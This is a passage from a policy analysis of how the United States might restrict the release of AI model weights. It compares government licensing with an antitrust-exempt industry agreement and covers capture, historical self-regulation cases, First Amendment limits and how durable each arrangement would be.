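That is about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three. A dangerous model could therefore fall below the FRONTIER Act's trigger within the first year and below Anthropic's trigger, which is ten times lower, in the third year.

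Meanwhile, developers keep building larger models. BIS observed in 2025 that the training compute of leading models was growing several-fold each year. If it grows fourfold a year, then in two years a trigger set at the compute of today's largest model will be a sixteenth of what the largest model uses, and many ordinary products may exceed it. Raising the trigger would spare those products but let through more small models that are dangerous.

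Capability tests do not have this problem, but they need constant updating. Once most models score near the top, a test no longer distinguishes a dangerous model from the rest. A model's training data may also have included the questions, which makes its score misleading. The comparison with existing tools also changes with every release. Anthropic argued that Amazon's finding was minor, in part because the public model Kimi K2.7 could do the same. The same comparison a year earlier might have given a different result.

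Testing weights is also difficult because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release, for example by giving it new software tools or letting it work longer on a problem. A company that hosts its model can test it again and tighten its safeguards. But an evaluator who approves publishing weights has to allow for improvements that nobody has made yet, so the threshold should be somewhat below the level that experts consider dangerous.

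Members of an agreement might revise a threshold within days, but agencies can also act faster than Congress. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted advanced AI chips in October 2022 and changed or clarified those controls in October 2023, in April, October and December 2024, and in January 2025. BIS issued some of these changes as interim final rules, which can take effect before the agency considers public comments. A statute that named the harm to prevent and left the tests to an agency would let the agency revise controls on weights at the same pace.

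Tightening a threshold is also more urgent than loosening one, because a developer may permanently release a dangerous model while officials delay. A delay in loosening makes users wait longer for a harmless model, which they may be able to use as a hosted service in the meantime. Congress could therefore let an agency tighten the threshold immediately and take comments afterwards, but require it to consult before loosening.

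### Whether the experts have to decide

Amodei concedes that officials often lack information, and points out that a technology's effects are often hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. These are reasons for officials to get better information, but they do not show that competitors should make the decision. Developers do not know in advance how strangers will use their weights either, and they know little about the defences of a hospital or a power company, which affect how much harm a release would do.

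Under the COVID-19 agreement, manufacturers and distributors sat on FEMA's committees and shared confidential information about their stocks, capacity and customers, but FEMA made the final decision about who got supplies when they ran short. Developers could similarly report their test results and help design the tests, while an official decided whether they could publish the weights. Companies often divide the work this way internally, with the researchers who test a model advising the executives who decide when to release it.

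Reddie observes that companies may have technical expertise that governments lack, but also strong commercial incentives that do not necessarily match the public's interests. Those incentives could also distort the advice companies give. A developer could choose tests that make its own model look safe or a rival's look dangerous, and officials who depended entirely on companies would not be able to tell. The government therefore needs enough expertise of its own to repeat the most important tests and notice missing ones, although it does not need to match a developer's whole research staff. In *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality* (Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock, 2026), the researchers Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock argue that governments should aggressively build this kind of capacity now, while the risks are still uncertain.

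Building technical expertise in government is not enough if officials ignore it. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June shutdown, but Transformer reports that the agency's evaluations had little influence. The decision came out of a struggle among people with access to the president, including Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. The government had people who understood the model, but the law did not require anyone to consult them. A mandate could require the deciding official to obtain a technical finding before blocking or approving a release, and to give written reasons for departing from it. In an emergency, the official could block publication first and obtain the finding within a few days, since the weights would still be private.

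## Capture by industry and accountability to the public

The companies that know most about a model also have the most money at stake in the rules for it. A company that captures a rule can use it to keep rivals out, or weaken it until its own products pass. Both can happen under a government mandate or an industry agreement.

### How companies could shape a mandate

Critics usually charge that large companies ask for tests that small ones cannot afford. Eric Miller, a regulatory adviser, makes this argument in *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner. He compares Amodei's proposals to letting makers of brand-name drugs design the approval process for generic ones. He argues that a ten-person startup could not pay for the tests or staff a compliance office, so businesses would end up buying access from companies like Anthropic.

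If the law has a high compute threshold, the price of testing is a fairly low barrier. Suppose a full set of tests costs $3 million. An AI chip that rents for $2 an hour performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations an hour, so a model trained with 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. The tests add roughly 2%. At 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in Anthropic's framework, training costs about $14 million and the tests add 21%. That increase would hurt a small company, but the framework exempts companies below its revenue and research spending limits.

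Waiting for approval may cost an open-weight developer more than testing does. The best open-weight model in December 2026 was only about three months behind the closed ones, so a three-month wait could leave a developer with a model that is no longer worth much. A company that sells access to its models can keep earning from older ones while it waits.

Companies can also influence what the tests measure. For example, the "as deployed" standard in Anthropic's framework is defensible, but it favours companies that sell access because their safeguards count towards a pass. The text of such a rule does not show whether its drafters cared more about safety or sales, so it is more informative to ask what the rule would cost them.

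Politicians can misuse a mandate too, by approving a friendly company's model and holding up a critic's. Amodei would therefore limit the grounds for blocking a model to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. He also asks for protection against political favouritism.

### How members could shape an agreement

Under an industry agreement, the members can set the threshold to suit themselves. In a hypothetical example, experts consider a model's weights dangerous at a score of 75 on a 100-point test. Alder and Birch are large companies that earn most of their money from hosted models but also publish the weights of weaker ones. Cedar is a startup that only publishes weights.

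| Developer | Score of the model it wants to publish | With a threshold of 62 | With a threshold of 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 58 | Publishes | Publishes |
| Birch | 61 | Publishes | Publishes |
| Cedar | 67 | Withholds, if it has joined | Publishes |

Alder and Birch set the limit at 62, which is 13 points below the danger level. Their own open models pass, but Cedar's fails even though it is 8 points below the danger level. Some margin is sensible, so Alder and Birch can defend theirs as caution, and an outsider would struggle to prove that they chose 62 for any other reason.

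Cedar could refuse to join, but that might hurt its business. Customers might ask for proof that its model meets the industry threshold, and cloud companies might each decide not to host a model that doesn't. Congress might later copy the threshold into law.

The members could also favour themselves without moving the threshold. Suppose the score is the average of a hacking test and a biology test. Birch's model scores 74 in hacking and 48 in biology, which gives 61. Cedar's scores 50 and 84, which gives 67. If hacking counted double, the results would be:

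Birch: (2 × 74 + 48) / 3 ≈ 65

Cedar: (2 × 50 + 84) / 3 ≈ 61

Birch would then have to withhold its model, and Cedar could publish its own. Members who know their own scores can pick the formula that suits them, and an independent tester would faithfully apply it.

The threshold can also be too high. If Alder and Birch each planned to publish a model that scores 78, they might agree on a threshold of 80. Neither would have a reason to object, and the people at risk from those releases would have no vote.

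### The dispute over "moat-digging"

On September 15, 2026, three days after Amodei's essay on pacing, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an antitrust exemption together. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he did not name Anthropic and said he was giving his personal opinion. He thought the regulations would protect established companies from challengers, and that the exemption made the request worse. The administration later made the same accusation in its "moat-digging" remark, which appears in Law360's headline. Investors call whatever protects a business from competitors its moat.

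Ferguson is right that an industry agreement combined with regulation is more dangerous than either alone. When companies agree to withhold a product, anyone outside the agreement can take their customers, so new entrants limit what the companies can gain. A regulation that keeps entrants out removes that limit. For model weights, the worst combination would be a threshold that the leading companies write and the government enforces against everyone.

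David Sacks had already attacked both requests on September 13. He told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down, but to stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He opposed an approval process that would supersede product liability, and questioned the independence of METR, the nonprofit that Amodei had suggested as an evaluator.

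Sacks wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was for the companies "to agree not to build it". But an agreement between competitors exposes them to antitrust suits, and four customers sued within the week. Product liability is also a poor substitute for a limit on weights. A court awards damages only after someone has been hurt, when the weights have already been widely copied, and the victim would have to show that the developer was responsible for what a stranger did with an altered model.

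Supporters of strong antitrust enforcement also criticized the request for an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in their Washington Monthly article, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. They do not reject safety talks, and they propose a way to structure them until the federal government provides leadership. Some of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's antitrust panellists also doubted the companies' motives.

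In August, before he asked for an antitrust waiver, Amodei responded to Sacks's charge that his strategy was "regulatory capture". Amodei replied that regulation can concentrate power or spread it, depending on what it requires. He compared fair institutions to courts, which can seem stuffy but protect vulnerable people better than mob justice. Anthropic's proposals, he wrote, put the heaviest burden on frontier companies and so help their challengers, including open-weight developers. He also supported Demis Hassabis's idea for a body like FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Sacks responded that an AI regulator would be a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state motor vehicle offices that Americans associate with long queues.

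Kahn (2026) sides mostly with Amodei in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. He grants that large restaurant chains cope with food safety rules more easily than family businesses do, but points out that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but they may not in an industry with only a handful of companies at the frontier.

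Amodei's answer is stronger for pacing than for weights. Slowing development of the most capable models holds back the leaders, including Anthropic, while others catch up. A limit on publishing weights requires Anthropic to give up almost nothing and most restricts the challengers he says he wants to help. Such a limit may still be right, but Anthropic's support for it would be weak evidence that the company is making a sacrifice. A promise by Meta or Amazon to withhold weights would be more convincing.

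### What happened in other industries

American carmakers are the best-known cautionary example of competitors agreeing to restrain themselves in the name of the public good. In 1955 they agreed to share their patents on pollution controls royalty-free, supposedly to reduce smog faster. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to hold back the devices they were supposed to be developing.

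According to the complaint, the companies agreed in 1961 to wait until the 1963 models to install a device that captures engine fumes on cars sold outside California, although they could have had it ready a year earlier and some had been willing to. They also told California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. In June 1964 the state approved four devices from independent suppliers, which allowed it to require such devices on 1966 models. Within about two months, the carmakers found that they could meet that date with their own devices.

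The carmakers settled in October 1969 without admitting the allegations, and no court tested them. A later European case has a firmer factual basis. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. All three admitted taking part, and Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the others.

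The carmakers' case shows how a joint safety project can turn into a promise that nobody will do better than the rest. California found out what was possible only because independent suppliers had built the safety devices that the carmakers were holding back, and the Justice Department could then sue because the carmakers had no immunity. AI developers could similarly agree on one testing method and discourage any member from adopting a stricter one. But they would be holding back a dangerous product rather than a safety device, so the carmakers' case does not show that an agreement on weights would be harmful.

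The chemical industry offers better statistical evidence. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1988 the American chemical manufacturers' association started Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental codes that every member had to accept. For years the programme had no outside inspections and no real penalties.

*Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examined Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, using the toxic emissions that 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies had to report to the government from 1987 to 1996. It weighted the chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility with others of its size and type. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to join the program, and members then improved more slowly than non-members.

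King and Lenox could not assign companies to the programme at random, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the data did not capture. But *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, used different statistical methods and covered a longer period. It found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. A likely explanation is that membership improved companies' reputations whether or not they cleaned up.

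The same could happen with AI. Six AI companies signed the White House accord of September 2026, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up one of its terms as "police yourselves". Companies could use their signatures to reassure the public without changing much. A breach of an agreement on weights would at least be public, but the members could still pass dangerous models by using weak tests.

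Self-regulation seems to have worked better in nuclear power. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the companies that ran American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It inspects and grades each plant about every two years, using teams that include engineers from other companies. Chief executives hear the grades in front of their peers, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance costs. Emergency automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two a year by the early 1990s. Government regulation also became stricter in those years, so INPO was not solely responsible for the decline.

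Joseph Rees explains in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that the companies took INPO seriously because another accident anywhere could have closed every plant in the country. Each company therefore had a stake in how well the others ran their plants. Most were local monopolies that did not compete for customers, so they had little to lose by sharing what they knew. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also put pressure on them. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left.

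AI developers are partly in this situation, since a catastrophe caused by one company's model could bring harsh rules for all of them. But they compete fiercely for the same customers, and no regulator can yet stop a release of weights the way the Commission closed Peach Bottom. INPO's inspectors could also return to a plant and find a fault they had missed, whereas a tester has only one chance before weights are published.

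Government mandates can also fail. From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between American states and what they could charge. According to a Senate subcommittee led by Edward Kennedy, between 1950 and 1974 the Board received 79 applications from companies wanting to start scheduled domestic service and granted none. California regulated flights within the state separately and allowed more competition. In 1974 the 338-mile flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco cost about $19, while the 399-mile flight from Boston to Washington cost about $42. Congress voted in 1978 to phase out the Board's control.

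Officials in a licensing office for model weights would get the blame for a dangerous release and little credit for a useful one, so they might refuse too many releases even without pressure from established companies.

Amodei's preferred model, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has failed in the other direction. It let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A House committee's 2020 investigation found that FAA managers had overruled their own experts at Boeing's request. It also cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents who did certification work reported possible undue pressure.

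### Who answers to the public

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that society must have a say in how AI is used. A government mandate and an industry agreement give society very different opportunities to have that say. The table compares a mandate run by an ordinary agency with an agreement under the Schiff–Banks bill and one under section 708 of the Defense Production Act.

| | Mandate | Schiff–Banks agreement | Section 708 agreement |
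|---|---|---|---|
| Who votes | Congress on the law; an appointed official on each model | The member companies | The members, subject to approval by officials |
| Public comment | Usually required for rules, but not for emergency orders | None | On the rules for making agreements |
| Published reasons | Required for rules | None required; the notice to the Justice Department stays secret | Officials must make formal findings |
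| Judicial review | Suit against the agency | Suit against the members, who can claim immunity | The same, though members must prove government supervision |
| Access to records | Freedom of Information Act, with exceptions for secrets | None for company files | Transcripts of meetings, except sensitive parts |
| Excluded developer | Can challenge a refusal | Can still publish; may lose a suit over a boycott | Can still publish; can complain to the supervising official |

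An agency's decision is easier to challenge in court than an industry agreement. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, courts can set aside agency action that is arbitrary or exceeds the agency's powers. A developer that was refused permission to publish would clearly have standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake to sue. A bank that had planned to use the model might also have standing, but it would have to show that the refusal caused its loss.

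The same bank would have more trouble challenging an immunized agreement. Without immunity, it could sue the members for raising its costs, much as the subscribers in the *Buist* case are trying to do. Immunity would bar that suit without replacing it, unless Congress added another remedy. Antitrust law also would not help people who fear that the members' threshold is too lax to prevent a dangerous release, because it protects them only from losses caused by reduced competition.

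Mandates do not always provide the accountability shown in the table, however. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most export decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act's requirements for public comment and judicial review. That is partly why the Commerce Department could restrict two Anthropic models in June without explaining its concern in detail. Courts can still hear claims that officials violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded their powers, but those claims are harder to win. Officials would therefore be much less accountable under an export control on weights than under a new statute with ordinary procedures.

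The federal review of frontier models in 2026 has been secretive as well. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported on August 4 that the White House did not plan to publish its criteria for vetting models, which only a select group of companies would know. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported two days later that smaller laboratories were unhappy about this. They had reason to be, because a developer that cannot read the criteria cannot prepare for them or tell whether officials are applying them evenly. Some test questions have to stay secret so that nobody can use them as instructions or train a model to pass, but the government could still publish the threshold and the procedure.

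Private arrangements can stay secret even when the government has the documents. A public interest group asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for safety reports that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had given it voluntarily. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a federal appeals court let the Commission withhold them because companies do not usually release such information to the public. INPO argued, plausibly, that plant staff would speak less openly if outsiders could read what they said. But without access to the reports, the public had to trust the Commission and the companies to act on them.

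Open procedures do not prevent capture. The Civil Aeronautics Board kept newcomers out for decades while holding hearings and explaining its decisions. But its records were public, so Kennedy's subcommittee could count the 79 applications. Under a secret agreement on weights, outsiders could not count the models that members had withheld or check how many were dangerous.

### When private companies exercise public power

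An agreement that binds only its members is a private contract, even if a statute protects it from antitrust suits. A constitutional problem arises if the government makes other developers obey the members' threshold. In the leading case, *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that let the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal, together with unions representing more than half of the miners, set maximum working hours for the whole industry. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the power went to private persons whose interests might conflict with those of others in the same business.

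Congress tried again with a law that let coal producers propose minimum prices but gave a federal commission the power to approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld it in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940). In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it again accepted a private company's role, this time in the federal fund that subsidises telephone and internet service, because the company advised the Federal Communications Commission, which made the decisions.

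Congress could therefore let developers draft a release threshold for the whole industry, but an official would need the power to change it. In 2020 Congress had a private authority write national safety rules for horse racing. A federal appeals court held the arrangement unconstitutional in 2022 because the FTC had to approve any rule that was consistent with the statute, even if it disagreed with the policy. Congress quickly gave the FTC the power to change the rules itself.

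A body like FINRA would face similar limits on enforcement. In 2024 another appeals court blocked FINRA from using a fast-track process to expel a brokerage before the SEC could review the decision, because expulsion would have put the firm out of business. An AI body might also have to wait for a government review before permanently barring a developer from publishing a model's weights. It could still order the developer to hold the release during the review, which would do much less damage than an expulsion.

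### What active supervision requires

Federal antitrust law allows a state to replace competition with regulation, and courts have also had to decide when private companies can claim the state's protection from that law. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court considered a state board on which six of the eight members were practising dentists. After dentists complained that other businesses were whitening teeth at lower prices, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering people to stop, and many did.

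The Court ruled six to three that the board was not immune. A regulator controlled by active participants in the market is immune only if the state has clearly expressed a policy of displacing competition and actively supervises the regulator's decisions. The supervisor must review the substance of a decision, not just the procedure, and must have the power to veto or change it. The supervisor cannot participate in the same market, and it is not enough that the state could have stepped in.

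This test applies to immunity granted by a state. California could try to shield an agreement on weights from federal antitrust law this way, but it would need a statute that clearly authorised the restraint and officials who reviewed each decision. Congress can grant federal immunity with less supervision or none, as it did for television in 1990. Section 708 comes much closer to meeting the test than the Schiff–Banks bill, which would fail because it requires companies to notify the Justice Department but gives the Department no power to approve or change their threshold.

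Congress could still borrow the test when it writes a federal exemption. In the invented example above, an official with access to the scores would ask why Alder and Birch had chosen 62 when experts put the danger at 75, and could raise the threshold if they had no good answer. The official would also have to review the formula behind the scores, because otherwise the members could still use it to decide whose model exceeded the threshold.

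## Lasting through court challenges and changes of government

Even a well-designed and properly supervised release threshold may not last, because a judge may strike down the law behind it or a new president may drop it. A gap of a few weeks in most regulation does little harm, but weights that a developer publishes during such a gap stay public.

### Whether weights are speech

The First Amendment bars Congress from "abridging the freedom of speech". Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which forbid speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. The Supreme Court has not decided whether model weights are speech, but if they are, a law that requires developers to get permission before publishing them is a prior restraint.

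The argument that the First Amendment protects the sharing of weights grew out of challenges to export controls on encryption. In the 1990s, the State Department refused Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, permission to share an encryption program. A federal appeals court ruled for him in 1999, reasoning that cryptographers use source code, the readable text of a program, to express ideas to one another. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled. The opinion has no legal force, but other courts have followed its reasoning. In a comment on open models, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, warned that the government might have to tailor its rules to satisfy the First Amendment (CDT, 2024). The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, noted that some commenters thought the First Amendment protected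 the sharing of weights.

Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that the encryption cases do not extend to model weights. People write source code for other people to read, but weights are billions of numbers that control what a machine does, and even a skilled engineer learns nothing by reading them. Weights convey information about themselves, but in his view that is not enough to make them speech. He borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who pointed out that a padlock is not speech, even though the best way to explain a new one is to hand it to someone.

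Rozenshtein allows some exceptions. A limit on weights might violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model at all, though he notes that most people use hosted models and never need the weights. The First Amendment would also apply if someone published weights to protest regulation, but the government could still win if it had an important reason for the limit unrelated to suppressing the message.

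Rozenshtein's point about hosted models works well for ordinary chatbot users but less well for interpretability researchers, who share weights so that others can check their results. For them, weights are closer to scientific data. He replies that even if the First Amendment protects scientific data, people mainly use weights to run a model.

Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, reaches the opposite conclusion, arguing that a language model's weights encode human writing that its developers selected and arranged. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that presenting a curated compilation of other people's speech is itself expressive, and Paradis sees no principled reason why encoding the compilation should remove its protection. The contents of a compact disc are protected even though people cannot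 read its etchings. Paradis also argues that weights carry a point of view, as a photograph does, because a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts.

Paradis would give weights strong protection as data that encode speech, and most algorithms less because they are instructions. *Governing AI R&D*, by Mark and Scher (2025), takes almost the opposite view. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not weights, which resemble the machine-readable code that the appeals court's opinion in Bernstein's case did not cover. Both work for organisations concerned about dangerous AI, and the conclusion fits their employers' concerns, but they base it on the same cases as everyone else.

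Paradis is right that a file can be speech even if nobody can read it raw. But people open a photograph mainly to look at it, whereas they run a model to produce new text or carry out tasks such as breaking into a computer. A threshold based on what a model can do would also treat the Fox News model and the MSNBC model alike. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* makes a similar point and adds that courts have repeatedly upheld such restrictions even on source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), for example, a federal appeals court treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech and still upheld an order against distributing it.

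A model's answers may have a stronger claim to First Amendment protection than its weights. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that the answers are speech and that treating them otherwise would let the government decide what AI may tell people. Under a limit on releasing weights, people could still get those answers through hosted access if the developer offers it.

### What a court would require of a licence

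If a court did treat weights as speech, it would next ask whether the rule targets their content. A rule that does has to pass strict scrutiny, meaning it must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, and courts strike down most laws under that test. A rule that doesn't target content only has to pass intermediate scrutiny, meaning it must serve an important government interest and leave people other ways to communicate.

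The Supreme Court's decision in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) is encouraging for regulators. The Court upheld a 2024 law that banned the video app unless its Chinese owner sold it. It assumed that the First Amendment applied, but used intermediate scrutiny because the government's concern was China's access to Americans' data, not the videos. The government could similarly argue that a limit on releasing weights targets a model's capabilities, not its content. But Mark and Scher warn that safety tests work by examining text. An official who refuses a licence because a model explains how to make a pathogen is arguably reacting to content.

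Mark and Scher think a licensing law could pass even strict scrutiny. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, partly because any help frees a group's resources for violence. Mark and Scher compare such help to publishing a dangerous model, which would reduce what attackers need to spend.

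A rule is not narrowly tailored if it restricts much more speech than necessary or leaves most of the problem untouched. A compute trigger used alone would have the first fault, since it would stop harmless models along with dangerous ones. The second fault is harder to fix. If a Chinese laboratory can publish an equivalent model three months later, a developer's lawyers will argue that the rule restricts Americans' speech without protecting anyone. The government faced a similar problem in 1979, after it got a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case when a newspaper published similar material.

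Whether a mandate survives in court also depends on its form. Mark and Scher think an outright ban would come close to the kind of restraint the Supreme Court rejected in the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, when it let newspapers print a secret history of the Vietnam War. To stop publication, the government must show direct, immediate and irreparable harm. A licence is an administrative restraint, which courts accept more readily if it comes with four safeguards. The table compares these safeguards with the emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act, the House bill described earlier.

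| Safeguard | Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|
| Clear standards | Imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines by deaths, injuries and damage |
| A prompt decision | A hearing and ruling within 30 days of a request; a provisional order lapses after 45 days at most |
| Review by a court | Only of a final order, except on constitutional grounds; a suit does not suspend the order |
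| Burden of proof on the government | Yes, at the hearing |

The bill does fairly well, though a judge might object to the third row. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that licensed films, the Supreme Court held that the censor had to approve a film or go to court quickly, and could block it only briefly in the meantime. The FRONTIER Act instead leaves the developer to sue. Anthropic's idea of having the agency sue for each remedy is closer to *Freedman*. Congress could prevent publication during the case by adding a short automatic hold and a deadline for the judge to rule.

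*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing regime should include First Amendment protections even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. This is sensible because the protections would require only some time and paperwork from officials, while a law without them might fail at its first hearing. Since *Trump v. CASA* (2025), a trial judge can generally block a federal policy only for the people who sue, but even one developer that wins a court order could publish its weights before an appeal.

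A mandate also needs clear authority from Congress. Under the major questions doctrine, courts do not let an agency use vague statutory language to claim powers of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that licensing would require new legislation. They add that the statute should define when a developer acquires a legal interest in releasing its model, because that interest determines which procedures the Constitution guarantees the developer.

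### When officials press companies to agree

The First Amendment restricts the government, so developers that decide among themselves to withhold weights do not violate it. An industry agreement can lose this advantage if officials push developers into signing.

Television offers a precedent from before the 1990 exemption. In the mid-1970s Congress was pressing the Federal Communications Commission to do something about sex and violence in programmes, and the Commission's chairman, Richard Wiley, met network executives and urged them to act. In 1975 the industry added a "family viewing" rule to its code, which kept programmes unsuitable for families off the air in the early evening.

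Writers, directors and producers whose programmes had lost the time slot sued, though the broadcasters did not. In *Writers Guild of America v. FCC* (1976), a federal judge in Los Angeles found that Wiley had threatened the industry with regulatory action and held that the supposedly voluntary rule violated the First Amendment. An appeals court vacated the decision in 1979 because the Commission should have considered the complaints first, and in 1983 the Commission cleared its former chairman. The case is therefore weak authority, but the dispute lasted eight years. An agreement on weights could face similar plaintiffs, such as startups and researchers who wanted to build on a model that its developer had withheld under pressure.

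They would have better authority in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). After a 2018 school shooting in Florida, New York's insurance regulator, Maria Vullo, allegedly told executives of the insurer Lloyd's that she would be less interested in its legal violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the National Rifle Association had stated a valid First Amendment claim, because officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing views the officials dislike. Courts distinguish coercion from persuasion by considering the official's tone and regulatory power, whether the listener took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. The ruling only allowed the association's suit to continue, and in 2025 an appeals court ruled that Vullo was personally immune from it.

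*Vullo* applies imperfectly to model weights. An official who wants a model withheld because it can write malware is not punishing an opinion, and a claim under *Vullo* fails altogether if weights are not speech. Plaintiffs would also have to show that government pressure, rather than the developers' own judgement, caused the decision to withhold the weights. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Court dismissed a challenge to federal pressure on social media companies largely because the plaintiffs could not show such a causal link.

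The government can pressure AI companies in many ways. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, warns that the government's power to sanction these companies has few clear limits and puts protected expression at risk. When Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, the Defense Department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation, but in September an appeals court upheld another made under a different law. After that, a company might not feel free to refuse an official's request to withhold a model, even a polite one.

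Active supervision makes an agreement more accountable but also increases its legal risk, because the more officials decide, the more the agreement looks like government action. Under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, officials initiate and approve the agreement, so it could face much the same free-speech challenge as a mandate. The Schiff–Banks bill, which requires only a notice, carries less of this risk but provides less accountability. A supervised agreement would be safer with the same safeguards as a licence, including a written standard and prompt access to a court.

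### What it takes to undo each arrangement

The first federal reporting duty for frontier models depended on an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. Developers had to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order less than 15 months later, on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. *Position* (2025), which calls for laboratories to publish small versions of their frontier models, lists the order among safety measures that the government has ended. The testing institute that the Commerce Department set up after the order survived under a new name, CAISI, which suggests that an office with staff and a budget can outlast the order that led to it.

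| Arrangement | Who can end it | What that takes | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress and the president | A new law, which usually needs 60 votes in the Senate | It continues, unless it has an end date |
| Agency rule | The agency, or Congress | Usually a new rulemaking with public comment and reasons | It continues |
| Executive order | The president | A signature | It continues |
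| Immunity with an end date | Congress | Nothing | It expires |
| Contract among developers | Any member, for itself | Notice to leave, or a breach | It runs to the end of its term |
| Company policy | The company | A decision by its managers or board | It continues |

The last column matters most for immunity. Repealing a permanent mandate takes a majority, but opponents can end a temporary immunity just by stopping Congress from extending it. The 1990 television exemption ended this way, on schedule.

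An agency rule is normally harder to undo than an order, because a court can reject a repeal that the agency has not justified. The Supreme Court did this in 1983, after the Reagan administration cancelled a rule requiring automatic seat belts or airbags in cars. Congress can cancel a recent rule faster, with a simple majority in each chamber and the president's signature, and the agency then cannot issue substantially the same rule again. Export rules are easier for an administration to drop. Commerce abandoned the 2025 rule on weights two days before companies had to comply.

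Even a statute depends on enforcement. Three days after the Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law, President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days, and he later extended the delay several times. Seventy-five days would be ample time to publish a model. But suspending enforcement does not erase the violation. The government generally has five years to seek a civil fine, so a developer that published weights under a friendly administration could still face a fine under the next one. A developer whose duty came from an executive order would face much less risk once the order was revoked.

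An agreement has more ways to fail because each member can leave. Suppose that six developers have signed and each has a 5% chance of leaving in any year. If they decide independently, the chance that all six remain after four years is

0.95²⁴ ≈ 29%

A statute with a 5% chance of repeal each year would have a 0.95⁴, or roughly 81%, chance of lasting four years. The comparison with an industry agreement is rough because one developer's departure would make others more likely, and a statute's risk of repeal rises sharply after an election. Repeal would also release every developer at once, but a single developer's departure from an agreement may be enough for a dangerous model's weights to be released.

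### The White House accord

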